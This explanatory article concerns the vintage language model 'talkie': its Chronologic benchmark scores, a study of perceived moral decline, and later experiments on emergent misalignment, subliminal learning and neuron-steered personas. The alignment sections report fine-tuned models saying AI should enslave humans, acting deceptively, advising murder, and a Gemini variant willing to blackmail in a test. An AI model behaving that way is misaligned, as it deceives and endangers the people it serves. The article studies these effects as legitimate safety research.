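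Every question comes with a description of the source. One asks how central Thomas Macaulay, a British official, was to the rise of Western education in India, and the model has to pick the answer that an Indian nationalist historian would have given in 1922. The historian's actual book credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. One of the wrong answers comes from an 1882 British government report that credits Macaulay. Both passages are authentic and sound old, so a model can't choose between them on style alone.

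In other questions, the model must supply a missing clause or opening sentence, write a line of dialogue for a character in a novel, or solve a textbook problem. Some questions have no answer. One, framed by a 1924 radio handbook, is about the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, which didn't exist until the 1940s, so the correct reply is "insufficient information". The lack of such antennas in talkie's training texts should help, but talkie also has to recognize that it lacks the information. It failed to do this when Willison asked it about SVGs, and answered with a confident story about pelicans.

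The first way of scoring doesn't ask the model to write anything. It compares the probability, averaged per token, that the model assigns to the real answer with the probabilities it assigns to three to seven wrong ones. This works only for models whose probabilities researchers can see. The main result is the Brier score, which rewards a model for being confident only when it is right. In its usual form, for $K$ options with probabilities $p_i$,

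$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $o_i$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect model scores 0. One that gives each of five options 20% scores $(0.8^2 + 4 \times 0.2^2)/5$, or 0.16.

talkie's base model had the best score, 0.1574, and its modern twin scored 0.1627. If *Chronologic* uses the usual form, both are close to what a model would get by spreading its probability evenly. The share of questions on which the real answer came out as the most probable shows a clearer difference. For missing clauses and sentences, it was 39.5% for talkie and 18.2% for the twin. Since the two models have the same design and the same training compute, this is some of the best evidence that old text gives a model a feel for old prose that web text doesn't.

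talkie may have had an unfair advantage, though. Many of the 187 texts come from Harvard's collection, so its training data probably includes some of the answers. Underwood and colleagues checked four modern models for memorised passages and found none in 240 attempts, but they didn't check talkie. Another of their results suggests that memory isn't the main reason for its lead. They trained a small modern model, Qwen 2.5 7B, a little further on 119 old books that don't overlap with the test. Its score on the missing passages jumped from 8.6% to 36.2%, nearly as high as talkie's.

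### Scoring free answers

In the second scoring method, the model writes its own answers to 520 simpler questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compares each answer with the real one without being told which is which, and the model passes if its answer is at least as good. In trials with known answers, Claude made mistakes in fewer than 5% of cases.

For the other 346, including all the writing tasks, a simple pass or fail would be too crude. Claude Sonnet 5 instead compares the model's answer with every real and wrong answer in turn. From the wins and losses, the researchers calculate a strength $\theta$ for each answer, much as chess players get a rating from their games. The formula is the one that DPO uses, in which the probability of winning depends on the difference in strength. They then turn the gap between the model's answer and the real ones into a score between 0 and 1:

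$$p_{\text{fit}} = \sigma\big(a + b\,(\theta_{\text{model}} - \theta_{\text{real}})\big)$$

They set $a$ so that an answer as strong as the average real one scores 0.9. In one example, models have to write as an American army engineer in 1861 on whether rifled guns will replace smooth-bore ones. GPT-4o's answer beat the two weakest alternatives, lost to two stronger ones, and scored 0.159. It suggested that both types would coexist "until rifled technology matures further", and the judge's instructions warn against answers that show too much knowledge of the future.

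The ranking changes completely under this method. The table gives both results as percentages, with dashes where *Chronologic* has no score:

| Model | Missing text, by probability | Writing, by probability | Missing text, free answer | Writing, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 1.5 | 12.6 |
| talkie, chat | 37.4 | 23.8 | 6.3 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 7.3 | 13.2 |
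| GPT-4o | – | – | 35.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | – | – | 91.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 93.0 | 71.4 |

talkie's chat model scored 32.9 on writing tasks, less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra. It came out ahead of GPT-4o, but the lead of 7 points is smaller than the 11 that Underwood and colleagues require for significance. On questions of knowledge and inference, which include the ones without an answer, it scored 22.6 and GPT-6 Astra 96.1.

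The gap in writing is smaller for human readers than it looks. The researchers had six people compare pairs of answers and found that the chance of a reader preferring the higher-scoring model starts at 50% and rises by about 5 percentage points for every 10 points of difference in score. If that holds for large gaps, readers would prefer GPT-6 Astra's answer to talkie's about 69% of the time.

### How talkie can be both first and far behind

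The results differ partly because talkie was compared with different models. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders see all of its models' probabilities, so GPT-6 Astra isn't in the first ranking. talkie came first in that ranking among seven open models or variants, including its own chat version and its twin.

The two methods also measure different abilities. To do well on the first, a model only has to assign a higher probability to a real sentence from 1871 than to an imitation. That is close to what pretraining on old text teaches, and it doesn't require following instructions. In the second, the model has to read the text on both sides of the gap, account for who is supposed to be writing, and write a sentence that fits. The chat model's score for missing text fell from 37.4 to 6.3 between the two methods. A small part of the drop is because the model can no longer guess from a list of options,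 but most of it is probably due to talkie's weakness at following complicated instructions.

By contrast, a modern model favors modern prose by default, so it may assign a real Victorian sentence a lower probability than a recent paraphrase. That is why some modern models did worse than chance on the first method. But when a question describes the source, a strong model can use its knowledge of the period to work out what such a writer would say. This depends on the description, and GPT-5.4's writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when the researchers gave it descriptions that belonged to other questions.

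Conversational training has mixed effects on talkie for similar reasons. It improved recall on HISTORY-EVENT twelvefold and more than doubled the score for free writing, but the score for knowledge and inference, measured by the probability method, fell from 44.0% to 25.1%. The base model is therefore the better choice for using talkie's probabilities, and the chat model for getting replies.

Underwood and colleagues think the two kinds of model suit different purposes. A model with accurate probabilities could help a historian study how manners changed, by measuring how likely a piece of advice from a 1910 etiquette book is in different decades or types of writing. No model they tested was good enough for that. A strong modern chatbot can produce at least one plausible answer, which might be enough for a history class.

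### Imitating the past with hindsight

*Chronologic* also suggests that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from modern models that criticise their own work, rather than from vintage models that know nothing of the present. When reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had to choose between the real answer and one of their own poor ones, they rejected their own 71% to 84% of the time. A model that can spot its bad imitations could in principle revise them.

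Progress so far supports this. The best OpenAI score for writing rose from 26.0 with GPT-4o in 2024 to 71.7 with GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026, probably without anyone at the company aiming for it. But GPT-6 Astra didn't improve on that score, and the remaining faults are caricatures. Characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and the women become too pious. Underwood and colleagues cite the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that understanding the past means bringing its outlook together with one's own. They argue that a model that has to talk to modern people must lose some of its purity anyway.

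This is persuasive for teaching and fiction, where the aim is a good imitation. It doesn't apply to forecasting tests, which need a model that wasn't trained on later events. A Claude model also scores the writing tasks, and it might favor a modern model whose portrayal of the period resembles its own. Its agreement with human readers reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, because those readers are modern too.

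### Talking to 1930 as an experiment

In September, Hiromu Yakura and colleagues, most of them at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, used talkie to study living people. Their paper, *Time Machine Experiments*, examines whether encountering the world of 1930 through talkie weakens the "illusion of moral decline". Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert showed in 2023 that people consistently think others used to be kinder and more honest, although surveys over several decades show little change in how people rate the morality of their own time.

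The researchers recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and registered their analysis plan in advance. The participants first rated, on a seven-point scale, how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. The researchers then randomly assigned 121 participants to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. The participants learned which kind of model they had only after they were assigned to it.

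The main task was a guessing game. Participants saw the start of a sentence, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is", and had to predict the model's verdict and its reason. For this sentence, talkie's answer was "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". Participants did this for four sentences from a pool of twelve, with up to three tries each. They chatted freely with the model before and after the game, then gave their ratings again. The researchers preferred a game to a long conversation because everyone would meet the same subjects, and because talkie soon loses track of the conversation.

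Perceived decline was the rating for people today minus the rating for people 100 years ago, so a negative number means that participants saw a decline. In the talkie group the average went from −0.80 to 0.07, and the illusion disappeared. In the GPT-5.5 group it only went from −0.61 to −0.54. The difference between the two changes was 0.79 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15), a moderately large effect. The talkie group's rating of people 100 years ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, but they didn't come to think better of people today.

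Participants in the talkie group were also more likely to report that the session had changed how they saw the past and present. They weren't significantly more likely to report reconsidering their own values. Many used the free chat to ask talkie about women's rights, race and homosexuality, while the other group tended to ask GPT-5.5 about its principles or politics.

### What changed people's minds

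Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the talkie session caused the change, but it is harder to tell which aspect of the session was responsible. Yakura and colleagues set out conditions that such a study should meet and acknowledge where theirs falls short. talkie and GPT-5.5 differ in size, style and ability as well as in their cutoffs, and only one group knew it was using a historical model. The researchers suggest using talkie's modern twin as the comparison next time, though it would first need conversational training.

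It is unclear which version of talkie the participants used. One appendix describes it as instruction-tuned, while another describes a model that has no instruction tuning and can't follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version seems more likely, since participants held conversations with it, but the two behave so differently that anyone repeating the study would need to know which was used.

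The choice of subjects probably contributed a lot to the effect. The twelve sentences cover matters such as interracial marriage, abortion and married women's work, and the two models took opposite sides on ten of them. GPT-5.5 often didn't take a side, so the researchers had to force it to. Participants therefore saw views from 1930 on the subjects where they differ most from today's, and then rated how much people back then valued kindness and honesty. Sentences about helping a neighbour or returning a lost wallet might have had much less effect.

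Perceived decline over the past 20 years also shrank 0.30 points more in the talkie group than in the other group, although talkie has no information about 2006. The researchers suggest that people who lower their view of 1930 adjust their view of the years in between to match. Alternatively, some participants may have guessed what the study was about and answered accordingly, which would affect their answers for both dates.

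Finally, some participants whose illusion weakened may have replaced one mistaken picture of 1930 with another. Nobody ran opinion polls on these subjects before 1931, so the researchers compared talkie's answers with the oldest Gallup results they could find, from 1936 onwards. The two agreed on five of eight questions. A third group that read real passages from 1930 on the same subjects would show whether talkie has any effect beyond that of reading a few old newspaper columns.

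## Alignment experiments on talkie, October 2026

The summer tests measured how well talkie represents the past. In October 2026, David Africa, an AI safety researcher, and Nick Levine, one of talkie's makers, used it to study language models in general. Modern models can behave in strange ways, such as giving nasty answers on unrelated subjects after training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour. It is unclear whether such behaviour comes from how language models learn or from their training text.

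The text is a plausible cause because the web is full of writing about AI. It has stories in which machines turn on their makers, essays by researchers who fear this could happen, and, since late 2022, a vast number of chatbot transcripts. A model trained on the web has learned how chatbots sound, including evil ones. Levine and colleagues raised this worry in April, and hoped that training on other sources would improve understanding of models' "personas, behaviors, and dispositions".

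Unless later text leaked in, talkie's corpus contains no chatbot transcripts. It may well contain a few stories about dangerous machines. In Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" (1899), a chess-playing automaton kills its inventor, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which reached New York in 1922, robots wipe out nearly all of humanity. But such stories are a tiny part of what people printed before 1931, and the machines in them don't answer questions from the public as chatbots do. If talkie has the same strange habits as a modern model, those habits can arise without training on a web full of AI stories and transcripts.

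### Emergent misalignment

*Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 paper by Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues, including Owain Evans, revealed the first habit. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the reply contains a security hole without warning the user, then asked the model questions unrelated to code. According to the abstract, as quoted by Willison (2025), the model asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a chosen set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

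"Misaligned" here means acting against what the developers and users want. The misalignment is "emergent" because the training examples contained only bad code, and the other misaligned behavior appeared without examples of it.

The most useful control kept the same insecure code but had the user say they needed it for a computer security class. The model fine-tuned on this version did not become misaligned, so the holes in the code can't be the whole cause. The effect seems to depend on what the code implies about its writer, who in the original examples is quietly harming someone who asked for help. Putting those examples in the prompt instead of training on them did not reproduce the effect.

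The usual explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning makes one of them more prominent. Evans told the 80,000 Hours podcast about a model that, before behaving badly, sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona". He also described something inside a model that researchers can adjust to make it more or less evil.

A rival explanation gives the web a much larger role. Modern models are trained on so many chatbot transcripts that they predict with high confidence how a normal assistant talks. Insecure code offered without a warning doesn't fit those predictions, so training on it may lead the model to imitate something other than a normal assistant. On this view, a model trained without chatbot transcripts would not have such strong predictions, and the effect should be weak or absent. Researchers can test this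 with talkie.

Later work made the effect easier to study. In a talk also called *Emergent Misalignment*, given a couple of months after the paper, Evans reported that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and also appeared in base models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) replaced the code with three datasets of bad advice on medicine, money and dangerous sports. Its small models were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier models. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, so talkie is easily large enough to show it.

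### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes the second habit, which is odder. The researchers told a version of GPT-4.1 that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the result. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The model that produces the data is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student.

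Misalignment can pass from teacher to student in the same way. A user who had had enough of their husband asked one student what to do. The student's advice became the headline of a news report on the research, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026).

The claim on that report's web page that scientists can't work out why this happens is too strong. According to *Subliminal Learning*, the summary posted on the forum LessWrong, the effect relies on the teacher and the student having similar base models. A mathematical result in the paper, simplified below, explains why.

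Suppose both models start from the same parameters $\theta_0$. Training the teacher to love owls moves its parameters a small distance $\epsilon$ in some direction $v$. On any input, its output then changes by about $\epsilon J v$, where $J$ is a table of how much each output changes with each parameter. The student now trains to match the teacher's outputs. If the training minimises the squared difference, one small step of size $\eta$ moves the student's parameters by

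$$\Delta = \eta\,\epsilon\, J^{\top} J v$$

To see how far this takes the student in the owl-loving direction, one multiplies it by $v$:

$$v \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\epsilon\, \lVert J v \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the step either moves the student towards the teacher in that direction or leaves it where it is. This is true whether the input is about owls, numbers or anything else. If the student had started from different parameters, the expression would contain two different tables, and the result could just as well be negative.

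The proof covers a single small training step, while real fine-tuning takes thousands, so Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. A student network learned to identify more than half of the digits correctly by imitating, on images of pure noise, some of its teacher's outputs that were unrelated to digits.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They trained models on lists of truly random numbers but skipped those they calculated would push the model away from, say, elephants. The model's favourite animal changed accordingly. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even those trained the same way from different random starts, so the numbers probably don't carry a hidden meaning that all models pick up from the web.

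### Both effects in talkie

Africa and Levine reproduced both effects in talkie. Subliminal learning is the less surprising of the two, because the mathematical argument for it doesn't depend on the pretraining data. If teacher and student are both copies of talkie, it should work as well as it does in models trained on the web.

No such proof exists for emergent misalignment. The result there shows that a model can become broadly misaligned without having learned from millions of transcripts what a normal chatbot sounds like. The explanation based on violated expectations therefore can't be the only one, unless the chat training gave talkie those expectations.

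Africa and Levine needed period-appropriate fine-tuning data to produce emergent misalignment. The control with the security class suggests that insecure code changed GPT-4o because GPT-4o can recognise it as harmful. talkie was not trained on modern code, so programs with and without a security hole are equally unfamiliar to it, and it can infer nothing about the programmer from either.

A bit of probability makes this clearer. Treat fine-tuning as a process that weighs up whether the writer of the replies is malicious or honest. Each reply multiplies the odds by a ratio:

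$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{malicious writer})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{honest writer})}$$

If the odds that a writer is malicious start at 1 to 1,000, and a malicious writer is twice as likely as a benign one to produce each reply, ten replies bring the odds to about even. For talkie and insecure code, the ratio is so close to 1 that even ten thousand replies would barely change the odds. Real fine-tuning is less tidy, but *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) discusses a similar "persona selection" account of what training does.

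The data also has to be harmful by the standards of readers in 1930. Advice to keep a can of kerosene beside the kitchen stove would qualify, since any household manual of the time would have warned against it. Advice to drink radium water might not, because it was sold as a tonic in the 1920s and talkie could easily associate the recommendation with an honest, up-to-date physician. A modern researcher might also overlook advice that a reader in 1930 would have found wicked.

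### Counting misaligned answers

The questions used to detect misalignment need as much care as the training data. One of the original questions is about what the model really thinks of women and men. If GPT-4o calls women inferior after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning has clearly changed it, but talkie gave Polay and colleagues that answer without any harmful training. Talkie can hardly understand another of the questions, which is about its thoughts on humans and AIs.

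The count is therefore meaningful only when compared with the count for talkie before fine-tuning, and preferably also with that for a copy fine-tuned on good advice from the same period. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge calls 15% of talkie's ordinary answers misaligned, 16% after training on good advice and 30% after training on bad advice. Only the 14-point difference between the two fine-tuned copies would be due to the bad advice. If the judge is a modern model, it may also call stern but sincere Edwardian answers misaligned, which would raise all three figures.

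Misalignment can occur without web text, but web text may still make it more likely. Training the base models of talkie and its modern twin on the same bad advice, in the same quantity, would show whether it does and by how much. Other experiments have found that the composition of the pretraining data affects how misaligned a model later becomes, so it would be rash to conclude from talkie that AI stories are harmless.

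### How much Claude might matter

Talkie's chat model may not be a clean test of the rival explanation, because it had some contact with a modern assistant. Claude judged its answers and then held conversations with it. Willison worried that later facts could get in this way, but for an alignment experiment it matters more whether talkie picked up modern norms for how to reply. If Claude's preferences taught talkie that a proper reply is helpful and harmless, bad advice could violate that expectation just as it does in GPT-4o.

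Subliminal learning in the strict sense shouldn't be how talkie picks up traits from Claude, because the two have different base models. But *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a November 2025 post, reports that normal-looking text can transfer positive sentiment about Catholicism, New York City or Stalin from one model family to another. Such text could presumably also transfer a general idea of how to be polite to users.

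Engels and Nanda of Google DeepMind give a reason to think that cleaning the conversations wouldn't help much. They examined some unwanted habits that a version of Gemini had picked up from fine-tuning on another model's answers, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. The habits remained when they removed small sets of prompts from the training data, but went away when they had a different model answer the same prompts. They could not find which examples, or which features of them, were responsible.

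By analogy, replacing Claude with a different conversation partner might resolve the doubt, but deleting every modern word from Claude's half of the conversations would not. If the partner doesn't matter, two chat versions of talkie, each trained with a different modern partner, should react to bad advice in the same way.

A simpler answer is to run the experiment on talkie's base model, which was trained without Claude. Emergent misalignment appears in modern base models, so it could in principle be tested there, although the fine-tuning examples would also have to teach the model the question-and-answer format. TypewriterLM offers another check, because the replies in its chat training use almost only words from old books. If the effect appeared in both models, Claude's influence would no longer be a plausible explanation.

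The objection is fairly strong against the rival-explanation test but weak against the subliminal learning result, because a student copy of talkie can pick up a preference from a teacher copy regardless of what Claude did to both beforehand.

### Evans's proposal for a 2010 cutoff

Evans, who worked on both original studies and gave vintage models their name, thinks that stronger ones should give cleaner results. Earlier work on emergent misalignment supports this. The effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, and the early small models often gave incoherent answers, which are hard to classify as good or evil. talkie's rating of 3.4 out of 5 for following instructions suggests that it has the same problem. However, the small models improved greatly with better datasets alone, so making talkie larger isn't the only way to get cleaner results.

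He has also proposed training models with a cutoff around 2010. There is far more text from before 2010 than from before 1931, and developers wouldn't have to transcribe most of it from paper. It also includes a lot of code and many discussions of security flaws, so researchers could probably run the original insecure-code experiment without inventing a pre-1931 substitute for insecure code.

Such a model would also help separate the effects of stories about evil AI from those of transcripts of AI assistants, both of which talkie lacks. By 2010 the web was full of stories about evil AI, such as the *Terminator* films and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but it had no transcripts of chatbots like ChatGPT. If a 2010 model became misaligned more easily than talkie, the stories might be the cause. If the increase appeared only in models with a cutoff after 2022, the transcripts would be a more likely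 cause. The models would have to match in size and training method, and newer text would still differ from older text in many other ways.

However, most of the text would still be in copyright, so the developers would lose the legal simplicity that determined talkie's cutoff. A cheap first attempt might use the existing models that finance researchers trained with a separate cutoff for each month from 2013. These have up to 4 billion parameters, which should be more than enough, since a model with half a billion showed the effect.

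### The Persona Library

Africa and Levine changed talkie by training it, whereas Breen's Talkie Persona Library changes single neurons while the model runs and leaves its parameters as they are. Breen mainly used the prompt "Who are you?", with no instructions about who to be, and tried two other prompts for selected neurons.

The method uses the fact that each neuron in talkie adds its own fixed pattern to the list of 5,120 numbers that a token carries through the layers. Breen's program adds an extra amount of that pattern after the neuron's layer:

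$$h_L \leftarrow h_L \pm \alpha\, r_L \frac{w_{L,n}}{\lVert w_{L,n} \rVert}$$

Here $h_L$ is the list after layer $L$, $w_{L,n}$ is the pattern of neuron $n$, and $r_L$ is the typical geometric length of the list at that layer. The plus sign turns the neuron up and the minus sign turns it down. The strength $\alpha$ starts at 1.25, which makes the added pattern longer than the list typically is. If the reply is incoherent, the program tries 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 in turn.

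The push applies to every token of the prompt and the reply. The program always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling at random. GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, then rates each reply for coherence and weirdness without information about which neuron produced it.

Turning up one neuron in layer 38 makes the library label the speaker a "Water-hen". Turning down one in layer 17 gives a "Departed Spirit", and turning down one in layer 28 gives the "Mayor of Vanity", which may come from the town of Vanity in John Bunyan's *The Pilgrim's Progress*. Other labels include an Egyptian sin-cleanser and Rebellion personified.

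Breen based the site on Joshua Fonseca Rivera's *Neuron Persona Library*, which did the same to every neuron of Qwen3-8B, a modern model. Without a push, Qwen3-8B introduces itself as a large language model developed by Alibaba Cloud. Pushing a neuron made it describe itself as something other than an AI (in one case, "I am a smallpox virus") in 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9%.

The same percentage would mean little for talkie, because it normally answers as a person. It gave the reply about a Virginian born in 1856 without being pushed. Rivera's library, which also has categories for talkie, therefore counts an ordinary person of the time as talkie's normal answer and looks for changes from that.

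Breen's collection is also much less complete. The first round took 10 random neurons from each of the 40 layers and pushed each one in both directions, covering 800 of about 1.1 million possibilities. Later rounds concentrated on promising layers, and one tried 5,984 more pushes and 813 pairs of neurons. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, picked 42 results from that round for being surprising, specific and readable. The gallery is a good place to find strange characters, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

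The labels also don't show what a neuron does in normal use. Breen warns that strong pushes can take the model outside its natural range. He also notes that no human reviewers have independently validated the labels, and that most neurons were tested with one prompt on a compressed copy of talkie. In the Qwen library, about a third of the replies to strong pushes changed just because they were processed in a different batch, although 536 of 580 clear personas survived a retest.

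The talkie library's controls are replies with no push. A stricter control would add a random pattern of the same length. If random patterns produced water-hens and departed spirits just as often, the characters would come from disturbing the model in general rather than from the individual neurons.

The two lines of work could be combined. Researchers could compare talkie's internal numbers before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, find the pattern that grew stronger, and strengthen it in a copy that wasn't fine-tuned while asking "Who are you?" A modern model might answer as a rogue AI from a film, but talkie would have to answer as someone else, perhaps a swindler or a poisoner from a Victorian novel.
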